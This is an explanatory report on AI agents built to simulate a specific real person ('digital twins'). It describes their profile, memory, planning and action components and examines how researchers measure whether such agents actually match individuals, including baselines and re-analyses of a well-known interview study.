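# How AI agents are built to simulate one particular person: profile, memory, planning and action

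## What is an agent that simulates one person, and what are its parts?

An agent that simulates one person is a computer program, built around a large language model, that is meant to answer questions and make choices as a particular real person would. That person, called the *target person*, might be a survey respondent, a patient, a shop's regular customer or the owner of an email account. *Individual simulation* is the attempt to reproduce what the target person says, decides and does. Many researchers call the finished agent a *digital twin*, a term that engineers in design and manufacturing used long before language models existed. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines the term in the usual way, as a general model combined with rich personal information about one specific person.

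People build these agents for different reasons. Social scientists want them because questionnaires and experiments with human participants are expensive, hard to scale and ethically risky (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *From Individual to Society*). Companies want them for market research. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, think the most important case for marketers is a twin made from data that firms already hold, such as loyalty programmes and repeat surveys. Other builders want an agent that stands in for its owner. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, imagine a virtual chief of staff that answers email as its owner would, a dating concierge that runs thousands of simulated first dates, and a chat window where grandchildren could ask for advice after a grandparent has died. *TwinVoice* (2025) also lists healthcare as a use.

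How closely an agent must match the person depends on its use. A firm testing a new yoghurt on a thousand digital twins can tolerate individual errors that cancel out on average. But accuracy on average doesn't help a woman whose agent accepts a dinner invitation she would have declined.

### Models, prompts, agents and personas

A *large language model* is a neural network with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it continues a text. Its developer sets them by training the network on a vast amount of writing. The *prompt* is the text the model receives for one request, including instructions, background and the question itself. Models can pick up new information from a prompt without any change to their parameters, so two pages of notes about a stranger can shift a general model's answers towards that stranger's. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang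 and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the abilities that made role-playing agents possible.

The *context window* is the most text a model can take in at once. The model itself keeps nothing between requests, so any fact about the target person must either be in the window each time or already be in the parameters. Developers put facts in the parameters by *fine-tuning*, which means continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as ten years of one person's messages.

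A language model on its own only returns text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), an *agent* also acts, observes the results and adapts to them. The book describes this kind of agent as a language model plus a *harness*, ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, reads the answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. Most agents in use assist somebody, but this report covers the book's other large group, agents that take part in simulations of human behaviour. Researchers call these programs agents even though many of them, such as one that answers a single questionnaire and stops, have little to observe or adapt to.

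A *persona* is a description of a person that shapes what the model writes. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where the persona describes the character the model plays, from personalization, where it describes the user. Given the description "a vegetarian with a short temper", a role-playing model should get angry when offered meat, while a personalized model should recommend vegetarian dishes politely and quickly. Individual simulation is role-playing in which the model plays a living person. Wellyanto and colleagues make the same distinction between personalized agents, which are tools adapted to their owner, and personal agents, which replicate the owner's voice and reasoning.

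### One person, a type of person, a character

Chen and colleagues divided personas into demographic, character and individualized ones. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the difficulties of each type. These differ enough that success with one type is little evidence of success with the others.

To simulate a type of person, a researcher gives the model attributes that a group shares, such as age, sex, occupation or party. Chen and colleagues give the example "You are a mathematician." The model then draws on whatever statistical stereotype it absorbed in training. A researcher can simulate a population by doing this for a few thousand invented respondents, then check it by comparing the spread of its answers with the spread in a real survey. Lin and colleagues see caricature as the main danger, because models tend to give uniform and socially desirable answers where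 members of real groups disagree. The Pew Research Center tested synthetic respondents of this kind, which it called digital twins. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and erred most for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Simulating a fictional character is different because the builder can work from novels, films or game scripts, which are often in the model's training data too. A good simulation of Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, is one that readers recognise. Where the model's knowledge of the character has a gap, it may invent something plausible that contradicts the book. Well-known historical figures such as Beethoven are much like fictional characters in this respect, since their biographies are in the training data and they can't be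 asked to check the simulation.

The model has probably never read anything about a private individual, so everything specific to her must come from collected data. She also keeps changing. Lin and colleagues stress that demographic and character simulations treat traits as more or less fixed, whereas a simulation of a real individual has to follow her behaviour and changing preferences over time. However, each simulated answer is either right or wrong, and the researcher can check it by asking her the same question.

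The literature does not always keep these three jobs apart. Mou and colleagues use "individual simulation" for groups with shared characteristics as well as for single people, and they put famous real people in the same category as invented ones. Chen and colleagues use "individualized persona" both for assistants that learn a user's tastes and for clones of the user. In one of their examples, an agent plays Socrates as a personal philosophy tutor, but the individualized part develops out of exchanges with the pupil, so it describes the pupil and not Socrates. Because the labels are inconsistent, it is more practical to classify a study by what it compared with what. A study that compared averages or distributions tested a population, and Wellyanto and colleagues warn that "a model can match a population while missing the person."

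### Where the four parts come from

Such an agent is usually divided into a profile, a memory, a planning step and an action step. This division comes from *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, which first circulated in 2023 and whose current version is Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025). The survey covers agents that play Minecraft, agents that write software in teams, and the invented characters who live in the simulated community of the 2023 Generative Agents system. Most of the systems in it were not built to simulate a real individual. Each group of builders had added modules to a language model in its own way, and the survey put the modules into one scheme. In 2024, Mou and colleagues treated the same four parts as the standard architecture for simulating individuals.

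| Part | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Facts, answers, interviews or messages from the target person | A description, or the raw material itself, to the other three parts |
| Memory | Events and statements as they occur; the current situation, as a search query | The stored items that bear on the situation |
| Planning | The situation, the profile and the retrieved items; sometimes the result of the last step | A line of reasoning or a schedule |
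| Action | The situation and whatever the other parts supply | A survey option, a sum of money, a click or a sentence, whose result can go back into memory |

In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the profile influences memory and planning, and all three influence action. They list three ways to get a profile: writing it by hand, generating it with a language model, or taking it from a dataset about real people. Generated profiles are useful for creating game characters, but they don't describe real people, so simulating a particular person depends on real data or on someone who knows that person well.

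An agent has two kinds of memory. Short-term memory is whatever is currently in the context window. Long-term memory is a store outside the model, which the harness searches when needed. The split exists partly because context windows were small in 2023. That reason has since weakened. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models could by then take in whole novels without a search step.

Planning is the part that changed most when general agents were adapted to simulate people. An agent that has to craft an iron pickaxe plans by breaking the task into steps that work. Mou and colleagues add what they call subjective planning, in which the agent reasons from the thoughts and feelings of the person it plays, and empathetic planning, in which it first infers how somebody else feels. The agent should now make the plan that the target person would make, even if it is a poor one.

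The scheme classifies software and was not derived from a theory of how people differ. Builders include some of its parts much more often than others. Mou and colleagues tabulate 50 representative works on individual simulation, a term they use broadly. The planning entry is blank for 43 of them, and only 11 have any long-term memory. Up to 2024, most systems described as simulating an individual were given a profile and a question and returned an answer.

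### One person, two requests

That may be enough, depending on the request. Marian Okell, an invented target person, is a 54-year-old district nurse in Preston. She is divorced, votes Labour and cycles at weekends. She has a son in Leeds and an 83-year-old mother who walks with a frame.

The first request is a single survey item, "The council should close the high street to private cars," with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The harness copies Marian's profile into a prompt, adds the statement and the options, and tells the model to answer as she would. The model returns one option and the harness records it, so the job takes a single call. Real prompts are similar. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), the basic prompt contains a participant's background data and up to seven messages the participant has already rated. It tells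 the model to predict the rating of a new message by comparing it with the old ones, to stay faithful to the past ratings, and to choose from fixed labels that run from "Very poor" to "Very good".

This example involves almost no memory, and the only planning is a comparison of one message with a few others. The seven old ratings could be called a memory, but most studies count them as part of the profile, and the distinction is largely a matter of convention. Whether the answer is right depends on the content of the profile. If it holds only Marian's age, sex, job and party, which is called *demographic prompting*, the model will probably choose "agree". That is a sensible guess for a Labour-voting nurse, especially if the profile also mentions the bicycle. The real Marian disagrees because every other Friday she drives her mother to the chemist on the high street, and her mother cannot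 manage the walk from the car park. One sentence about this in the profile would correct the answer. An interview might have brought it up, but a form with boxes for age and occupation would not. This is why a 2024 study of 1,052 people, the best-known experiment in the field, gave its agents the transcripts of two-hour interviews.

The second request comes from Marian's sister, by text message, on a Thursday in March: what are you doing with your free Saturday?

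The profile still matters, but it isn't enough here because nothing in it is about this Saturday. The harness has to search the long-term memory for items relevant to a free day in March. Suppose it finds four. On Tuesday Marian wrote to a colleague that her knee was bad again. She has been promising since February to mend her mother's gate. On her last few free Saturdays she did not get to the supermarket until nearly noon. Her son has said that he "might" come over, but he came only one of the five times he said this before.

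The planning step must reproduce Marian's priorities, including the one that makes little sense to an outsider. She starts with whatever she feels guilty about, so the gate comes first and the shopping waits. She skips the ride and keeps the whole afternoon free for her son, who most likely won't come. A competent general assistant would instead plan an efficient day, with shopping first, then the gate, a gentle ride if her knee allows, and her son at three.

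The action step has to turn the plan into a message Marian would send. She sends her sister short texts with no greeting, and she wouldn't mention her son because her sister has opinions about him. A timetable with four entries would describe the day correctly but immediately show that Marian didn't write it. If her son cancels on Friday evening, the harness records this in memory, and the planning step runs again to plan a different afternoon.

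Without the stored items, the same model would still have produced a Saturday for a 54-year-old nurse in Preston, perhaps a farmers' market, a bike ride, coffee with a friend and an early night. A stranger would believe it, but her sister wouldn't. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) measured a similar gap using one volunteer's private messages, collected over about ten years. The methods it tested did far better when strangers judged the replies than when the volunteer's acquaintances did, and a reply could seem human without seeming to come from the volunteer.

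Each part has to capture something particular to Marian. The profile needs her Fridays at the chemist, the memory needs the gate, the planning step needs the afternoon she keeps free against the odds, and the action step needs the message that leaves her son out. Without these details, the agent will still always produce an answer, but that answer will fit another nurse in Preston equally well.

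## How can one tell whether an agent matches the person?

To test an agent, researchers usually leave some of the target person's answers out of its profile, ask it the same questions and compare its answers with the person's. They call the questions used this way *held-out questions*.

Researchers have not agreed on how to compare an agent with the person it simulates. For *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched 1,676 papers on role-playing agents and kept 122. They sorted the measures in those papers into seven families, among them task performance, psychological tests, text quality and fairness, and judged that researchers often chose among them arbitrarily. Most of these families are irrelevant to an agent that simulates one private individual, because a reply can be well written, consistent and free of prejudice without being what that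 person would have said.

Marian's own answers can vary too. If someone asks her the same question two weeks later, she may tick the neighbouring box, and it would be unfair to expect an agent to match her better than she matches herself. Careful researchers therefore ask participants every question twice and measure how often they repeat their own answers, which is called the *test-retest agreement*.

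### What the participants answer

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave the 1,052 participants in their interview study the usual instruments: a social survey, a personality inventory and a set of games with real money (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*).

The General Social Survey is a long-running American survey on matters such as government spending, race relations and the existence of God. Park and colleagues used its core questions, which every round repeats. Of these, 177 have fixed options and six take a number as the answer. The Big Five inventory has 44 statements about oneself, and the participant rates her agreement with each. The researcher reverses the ratings of statements worded in the opposite direction, then averages the ratings for each trait to get scores from 1 to 5 for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness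 and neuroticism.

The games record what people do when it costs them something:

- In the dictator game, a player splits $5 with a stranger who has no say.
- In the trust game, the first player has $3 and sends any part of it to a second player. The money triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to send back. Participants play both roles, which count as two games.
- In the public goods game, four players have $4 each. Whatever they put into a common pot doubles, and all four share it equally, so a player who puts in a dollar gets only 50 cents of it back.
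- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns $8 and the other $2.

A player who cared only about money would give nothing and always defect. To compare the games, the researchers convert every choice to a number between 0 and 1.

Two weeks later the participants repeated everything except the interview. Their second answers give an upper benchmark for each instrument. Park and colleagues also calculated what a program would score by guessing at random, and by predicting the same thing for everyone (the most common answer on the survey, the average on the other two instruments).

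| Instrument | Measure | Random guessing | Same prediction for everyone | The participants themselves, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (150 questions) | Exact matches, higher is better | 35% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
| Big Five (scores from 1 to 5) | Average difference, lower is better | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Five games (choices from 0 to 1) | Average difference, lower is better | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

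To show that it matches individuals, an agent has to predict their answers better than a method that makes the same prediction for everyone. The upper limit is how well the participants' own second answers match their first. The gap between these two scores is about 20 percentage points on the survey but only 0.07 in the games, so the games leave very little room to tell a good agent from a poor one.

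Another weakness of famous instruments is that the model's training data probably includes descriptions of them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, avoided much of this problem by running 19 studies with 164 outcomes, many of them on new material. One study tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly written one. Success on the classic version may therefore come from recalling the literature rather than simulating a person.

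### How to score the answers

For questions with a few fixed options, the simplest score is the share of exact matches:

exact-match accuracy = questions on which agent and person choose the same option ÷ all questions

This treats "agree" in place of "strongly agree" as just as wrong as "strongly disagree". Where the options form a scale, many researchers give credit for near misses:

scaled accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute difference ÷ range of the scale)

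If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the agent predicts 6, the agent is one point off out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. A score of 0.7 is poor, because random answers averaged 0.629 across the outcomes Peng and colleagues studied.

To allow for people's own inconsistency, one can divide by it:

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy ÷ person's test-retest agreement

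A normalised accuracy of 1 means that the agent predicts the person's answers as well as she repeats them. The 85% that made the interview study well known in 2024 is a normalised accuracy. Even giving everyone the most common answer scores well above zero, at 59.3 ÷ 79.5, or about 0.75, on the survey in the table. The result also depends on how long the researcher waits before the second round. On 108 of 131 survey questions, Park and colleagues found their participants more consistent over two weeks than published reliability estimates from interviews two years apart would suggest. A longer wait makes the person look less consistent, which raises the agent's normalised accuracy even though the agent is no better. The method also fails for average differences, because a person who repeats her answers exactly has a difference of zero, and dividing by zero is impossible.

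Correlation, written *r*, measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 when they do so perfectly and 0 when there is no linear relation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a person's answer, y is the agent's prediction, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Studies of digital twins use this formula in two different ways.

*Correlation across questions* compares one person's answers with the agent's over many questions. Park and colleagues computed it for each participant and then averaged. But some statements are more popular than others. Nearly everyone agrees more with "children should be safe at school" than with "I enjoy filling in tax forms", and an agent that reproduces this difference will correlate well with Marian and equally well with her neighbours. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured this effect using the answers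 and digital twins from Peng and colleagues' studies. For 1,567 participants, other people's average answers correlated 0.415 with the participant's own, while the answers of the participant's digital twin correlated 0.350.

*Correlation across people* takes one question and compares all the participants' answers with their agents' predictions. A question's popularity can't raise the score because only one question is involved. The score is high only if the agents of people who gave higher answers also predict higher answers. Peng and colleagues use this version, and they point out that it partly explains why their average of about 0.20 looks so low beside the correlations Park and colleagues report.

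A tiny example shows how much the choice of score matters. Three people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Own answer | Agent A's prediction | Agent B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Agent A is off by 1, 0 and 1, and agent B by 0, 1 and 1. Both have a mean absolute difference of 0.667 on a range of 4, so both have a scaled accuracy of 1 − 0.667/4 = 0.833. Both also match one answer out of three exactly. But agent A predicts the same answer for everyone, so its predictions don't show who agrees more than whom. Its correlation across people is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero. Agent B puts the three people in the right order, and its correlation is 3 ÷ √(2 × 4.67), or about 0.98.

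Agent A is better for a council that wants to know how popular a proposal is, because its average prediction equals the human average of 4, whereas agent B's is 3.33. Agent B is better for a canvasser who wants to know which doors to knock on. Its error is also easy to correct once noticed. Adding 0.67 to each of its predictions raises its scaled accuracy to 0.889, but no constant added to agent A's predictions will separate the three people.

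The same thing happens with real data. In one of Peng and colleagues' studies, participants rated how much they felt a lack of control. Scaled accuracy barely differed between twins with only demographic data (0.892) and twins with the full record of the person's earlier answers (0.907), but the correlation across people rose from 0.105 to 0.555.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Correlation across people shows whether an agent distinguishes individuals. A low correlation may mean that the agent is missing something real about the person, or that there is little to find because people answer partly at random. Ahn and colleagues separate these possibilities by splitting each answer three times.

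The first split is between the *item mean*, which is the average human answer to the question, and the person's deviation from it:

answer = item mean + deviation

Suppose the average answer to the statement about closing the high street is 3.4 on the five-point scale, and Marian ticks 2. Her deviation from the average is −1.4. *Individual fidelity* is how well an agent predicts deviations like this one. An agent can predict the average correctly without any information about her.

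The second split concerns what would happen if she answered again:

deviation = stable signal + noise

The stable signal is what Marian's answers have in common from one occasion to the next, and the noise is the rest, such as the effect of a hasty reading, a bad mood or an arbitrary choice between two boxes. Suppose her answers would average 2.2 if she were asked many times and never remembered the earlier occasions. Her stable signal is then −1.2, and today's noise is −0.2.

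The last split is of the stable signal:

stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal

The *person signal* is Marian's general tendency, the average of her stable deviations over all questions. Some people tick higher numbers than others. If Marian's answers run 0.3 above other people's on average, her person signal is +0.3, and −1.5 is left over for this question. That remainder is the *person-by-item signal*, which here comes from her mother and the chemist. The parts add up again: 3.4 + 0.3 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.

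Researchers can't ask a person the same question many times and have her forget her earlier answers, but two rounds are enough to estimate how much stable signal and noise contribute to the deviations across a whole sample. If noise on one day is unrelated to noise a month later, only stable signal can make the two sets of deviations similar. Ahn and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions and repeated some of them about four weeks later. They fitted a statistical model to 49 repeated questions with ordered answers, with separate terms for the person, the question and the combination of the two. Stable signal made up 61.2% of the variance in deviations, and noise made up the other 38.8%. Most of the stable signal was person-by-item signal.

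To score an agent on deviations, Ahn and colleagues first put every answer on a common scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is the lowest option and 100 the highest. They then subtract the human item mean from both the answer and the prediction, and calculate

de-meaned R² = r², where r is the correlation between (answer − item mean) and (prediction − item mean) over all pairs of a person and a question

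In the example with three people, the item mean is 4. Agent A's predicted deviations are all zero, so it gets no credit. Agent B predicts deviations of 1, −1 and −2, and the true deviations are 1, 0 and −1, so its de-meaned R² is about 0.96. As with any correlation, the score can be high even when the predictions are all too low or too spread out, so it should be reported with a measure of error size.

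An agent that predicted every person's stable signal exactly would still miss the noise in their answers. Because that noise is unrelated to the signal, the agent's squared correlation with the answers would equal the stable signal's share of the variance, which sets a ceiling of 61.2% in Twin-2K-500. A person's own earlier answer predicts less well because it has noise of its own. The two rounds of answers correlate at 0.612, which gives a de-meaned R² of only about 37%. So an agent could in principle predict Marian's answer better than her answer from last month does.

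The ceiling rests on the assumption that noise is unrelated to the prediction. That is reasonable for a profile written weeks before the test, but it would not hold for an agent whose memory included Marian's sleepless night before the survey. Part of the noise here is whatever happened to a person that day. A real change of mind within the four weeks is also partly counted as noise.

Finally, one can test which part of the signal an agent captures. Ahn and colleagues split both the human answers and the agent's predictions into a general level for each person and a remainder for each question. They then calculate how much of the human variation in each part the agent's matching part can predict. In Twin-2K-500, the agents recovered about a tenth of the signal in the remainder (the person-by-item signal).

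### What a sound test compares the agent with

The most important comparison is with a program that has no information about the target person. For ordered scales, this program predicts the item mean, and for unordered options, it predicts the most common answer. The average must exclude the target person's own answer, which would give the baseline an unfair advantage. Ahn and colleagues divide the participants into five groups and predict each group's answers from the averages of the other four.

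The item-mean baseline changes how we should read some well-known results. In Twin-2K-500, participants reproduced their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.6 out of 100. The digital twins reached 72.7, a normalised accuracy of 89%, but the item mean reached 75.6, or 93%. The item mean beat the agents in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined.

Comparing an agent with a majority-answer baseline may be unfair, because the baseline is made from other people's answers to the question and the agent has usually seen none of them. For that reason Jia and colleagues (2026), whose agents answered a survey in place of its participants, left majority-answer baselines out of their comparison and treated them as oracles. The objection is sound if the claim is that an agent can save a researcher from having to ask anyone, because a good guess at the average is then useful. It doesn't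 defend a claim about individuals, because an agent that does worse than giving everyone the same answer has not shown that it adds anything about the person. Taking the baseline from older data partly solves the problem. Park and colleagues got 56.3% of answers right on 132 questions by using the most common answers from the public 2022 round of the General Social Survey.

The *empty persona* is a related control that needs no human answers. The researcher runs the same model with the same prompt but leaves out everything about the person. The remaining accuracy comes from the model's general knowledge. In the studies by Peng and colleagues it was 0.734, only 0.014 below that of twins with the full record. The empty persona's correlation across people was 0.080, even though it had no information about them, because some participants had seen different versions of a question and the model's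 answers varied with the wording. Without this control, a researcher could mistake such an effect for knowledge of the individual.

Another check is to assign the predictions to the wrong people and see whether they fit less well. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain that randomly shuffling predictions among participants can leave the average, the distribution and the difference between two experimental groups unchanged. Comparing only those measures would therefore not reveal that Marian had been assigned a plumber's answers. Wang and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which the predictions are all wrong in the same direction but keep people in the right order, as agent B's nearly do. A small sample of real answers can correct this error, but it can't create information about individuals that the predictions never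 contained.

Ahn and colleagues carried out the shuffle on the twins from Peng and colleagues' studies, reassigning each twin's predictions to another participant in the same study 10,000 times. De-meaned R² was 4.44% with the correct pairing, but averaged 0.002% across the shuffles and never exceeded 0.036%. The twins therefore contain some information about their own people, but very little.

Ahn and colleagues also estimated how much the profile could have revealed. They trained an ordinary regression to predict each deviation, using the records behind the profile as inputs and other participants' answers to the target question as training data. It scored two to three times as high as the agents. The agents never saw such training data, so the comparison is unequal, but it does show that the records contain more about the person than the agents extracted.

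The remaining danger is that the profile already contains the answer to a test question. Park and colleagues had a language model compare every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs, and checked the results by hand. They dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. For example, the interviewer had asked, in almost the same words as the survey, whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. The interview-based agents got 72.4% of answers right with those questions included and 69.4% without them. When agents had survey answers in their profiles, the researchers removed the question being tested from the input, and for the Big Five they removed every statement about the same trait.

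Near-duplicate questions are harder to judge. One survey question asks whether sex before marriage is wrong, and another asks the same about people aged 14 to 16. If the agent is meant to fill gaps in a questionnaire, using the answer to one to predict the other is legitimate. If the claim is that the agent can handle questions unlike any in its profile, the test should withhold the whole group of related questions. Park and colleagues also ran this version.

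### How often researchers have tested individuals

Few studies have put their agents through a test of this kind. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, published or posted since January 2023, that propose, use or test language models as substitutes for human respondents. They classed 61 as favourable to the idea, and 52 of these report experiments. The reviewers recorded the most demanding comparison in each of the 52:

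| Most demanding comparison with human answers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Averages or other group-level figures | 35 |
| Spread or shape of the distribution of answers | 11 |
| Each participant's own answers across several questions | 6 |

All six papers in the last row average some measure of error or agreement over raw answers. A program that gives everyone the same prediction can do well on such measures, but none of the six papers reports the item-mean baseline or its equivalent. The six include the 2024 version of the interview study and the paper that introduced Twin-2K-500, the two main sources of optimism about digital twins.

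Some of the 35 papers in the first row do look at individuals in a limited way, because the reviewers' strict rule also put papers there that compared one answer per person with one prediction. The reviewers did not grade the 16 critical papers, which include Peng and colleagues' tests of individual people, so the count covers only evidence offered by supporters of these agents. Some of that evidence has since improved, as the November 2026 revision of the interview study includes the most-common-answer baseline. Agents with only a demographic profile beat that baseline by about one percentage point.

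## What must the profile contain?

One percentage point is a small gain, but the demographic profile in that test held only five facts about each participant: age, gender, race, political ideology and party. A builder can draw on much more, such as a paragraph the target person writes about herself, her answers to earlier surveys, a long interview, or records of what she has bought and watched. A language model can also turn any of these into a new text. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that no set of inputs ever captures a person fully, so every digital twin is a "lossy representation". The builder has to make sure that the missing information doesn't affect the target person's answers.

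Park and colleagues gave the same model different profiles of the same 1,052 Americans, so their study is the most direct comparison of these sources.

### Two hours with an AI interviewer

A survey firm recruited the participants from an online panel in the summer of 2024, with quotas for age, gender, region, race, education and party. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round, and 1,052 of them completed the second about two weeks later. This final sample was more female, more Democratic and better educated than the country's population. Only 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%.

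In the first round, the interview came before the surveys and games. Its questions came from the American Voices Project, in which sociologists interview a representative sample of Americans for about three hours each. Park and colleagues shortened the script, mainly by cutting quick-fire questions about spending and life during the pandemic. They used other researchers' script so that they could not, even by accident, tailor the questions to their tests.

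The interviewer begins by asking for the story of the participant's life and allows more than ten minutes for it. It then asks about family, neighbourhood, the police, voting, race, health, religion, debts and work, and ends by asking what the participant hopes for and values most. Nothing in the script resembles a personality inventory or a game with money. Marian's trips to the chemist could have come up when the interviewer asked how her days vary across a typical week, or when it asked whether a loved one's health had been a problem.

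A script can't anticipate such details, so the program also writes its own follow-up questions:

1. It reads the scripted question aloud word for word, and a speech-recognition model turns the participant's spoken answer into text.
2. It has a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, condense what the participant has said into short notes, such as a place of birth or a liking for the outdoors.
3. It sends GPT-4o a second prompt with these notes, the last 5,000 characters of the conversation, and the scripted question reworded as something the interviewer has to learn. GPT-4o first writes three or four sentences on how far the participant has answered and what else would be worth asking. It then writes the interviewer's next remark.
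4. When the participant has answered the question, or its time limit runs out, the program goes on to the next one in the script.

For example, if a participant says she was born in New Hampshire and enjoyed nature there, the interviewer asks about trails or places she remembers, but if she says she is a dentist, it moves on. Step 2 uses notes because the models of the time tended to overlook details in very long prompts.

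The AI interviewer asked an average of 82 follow-up questions on top of the 99 in the script. Participants spoke 6,491 words on average and the AI interviewer 5,373, or about 45% of the total. Participants knew beforehand that they would be speaking to an AI. In 35 pilot interviews, 10 by human interviewers and 25 by the AI interviewer, the two kinds of transcript worked equally well for predicting survey answers. The pilot was small, but it is the study's only evidence on whether using an AI interviewer instead of a human lowers quality.

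### What each kind of profile adds

To build an agent, Park and colleagues put a participant's profile into a prompt with up to four survey questions. They told the model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to answer exactly as this person would. Everything except the profile stayed the same. These are the results in the November 2026 revision:

| Profile | What the model received | General Social Survey, exact matches | Big Five, average error |
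|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prediction for everyone) | Nothing about the person | 59.3% | 0.65 |
| Self-written paragraph | A short description by the participant, as if for a stranger | 59.7% | 0.63 |
| Demographics | Age, gender, race, ideology, party | 60.4% | 0.65 |
| Survey answers | The participant's other answers to the survey and the personality inventory | 69.3% | 0.49 |
| Interview | The full transcript | 69.4% | 0.57 |
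| Interview and survey answers | Both | 72.8% | 0.47 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | | 79.5% | 0.30 |

Agents could gain about 20 percentage points on the survey. A profile with demographics gains about 1 of these points, one with an interview about 10, and one with both an interview and survey answers 13.5. Fuller profiles also reduced several distortions in the sample as a whole, but they did not help in the economic games.

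Demographics are easy to collect, and a model can infer a good deal from them about the groups a person belongs to. But they don't show how she differs from other members of those groups, and these differences are large. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) that people with identical basic demographics had a Cohen's κ of only around 0.5 when their answers were compared. A κ of 0 means two people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree.

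The self-written paragraph did no better overall than the five demographic facts, even though the participant chose what to put in it. On survey questions about political attitudes, agents with the paragraph reached a κ of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for agents with demographics. On questions about facts and behaviour, they did better, at 0.15 against 0.08. One sample paragraph, by a 20-year-old New Yorker, mentions sport, travel, restaurants, friends and a younger sister. Most people probably describe themselves to a stranger like this and leave out whom they vote for.

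The model mattered less than the profile. Park and colleagues also ran all five profiles with the older GPT-4o. Accuracy was about four points lower on average, but the profiles ranked in the same order. With Claude Opus 5.5, replacing the demographic profile with the combined one raised accuracy by 12.4 points, about three times the average difference between the two models.

A thin profile also works better for some people than for others. With demographics alone, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups. The gap was 4.5 points with survey answers and 5.2 with survey answers and the interview together. The groups differed by the same 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers. The interview alone did not reliably narrow the ideological gap, and it widened the gap between racial groups from 1.8 points to 3.6, although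 participants' own consistency varied by race about as much. In 2024, Park and colleagues reported that interviews reduced the gaps for both ideology and race. For ideology, the revision supports this only when the profile includes survey answers.

### Where the 85% came from

The well-known 85% figure comes from the first version of the study, in 2024. Its agents ran on GPT-4o, and their profiles consisted of the transcript plus notes GPT-4o wrote about it in the roles of four social scientists. The agents matched 68.85% of the participants' answers to 177 survey questions. The participants matched 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later, so the agents' normalized score was 68.85 ÷ 81.25, or about 0.85. By the same method, agents with demographics scored 0.71 and those with the self-written paragraph 0.70. The 85% therefore measures accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency,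 and the agents got almost one question in three wrong.

The revision leaves out the 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which lowers the same GPT-4o agents' accuracy to 65.6%, or 0.83 after the same division. With Claude Opus 5.5, the interview agents reach 0.88 and the combined agents reach 0.92. Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy next to the participants' own consistency in their main text.

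The revision also changed the finding on surveys. In 2024, Park and colleagues concluded from a test with 100 participants that interviews were better material than survey answers. The agents built from survey answers scored only 0.76 in that test, but the researchers had withheld every answer in the same category as the question being asked. In the revision they withheld only the answers to the questions being asked, and the two sources tied.

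This tie may slightly overstate how well the survey agents do. Their profiles and the test questions come from the same sitting, so the participant's mood or haste can affect both. When Park and colleagues compared the agents with the second round of answers, the interview agents scored 68.5% and the survey agents 67.7%.

### Finding an answer and inferring one

A transcript sometimes contains the answer to a question in the reply to a different one. A participant who is asked about her health and says she is too disabled to work has also told the researcher whether she has a job. In other cases the model has to infer the answer from what the person said and from its general knowledge. One participant had been on disability benefits for about 17 years, so presumably had no supervisor at work. Another usually voted in every election, so probably voted in 2016.

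To measure how often each happens, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and look for the answers to 150 survey questions. It found the answer outright for 10.5% of a participant's questions, and enough to infer it with reasonable confidence for about another 31%. Most of these questions were about the participant's circumstances. The transcripts contained or implied 70% of the answers to questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of the answers to questions about political attitudes. For 67 of the 150 questions, no participant's interview contained the answer.

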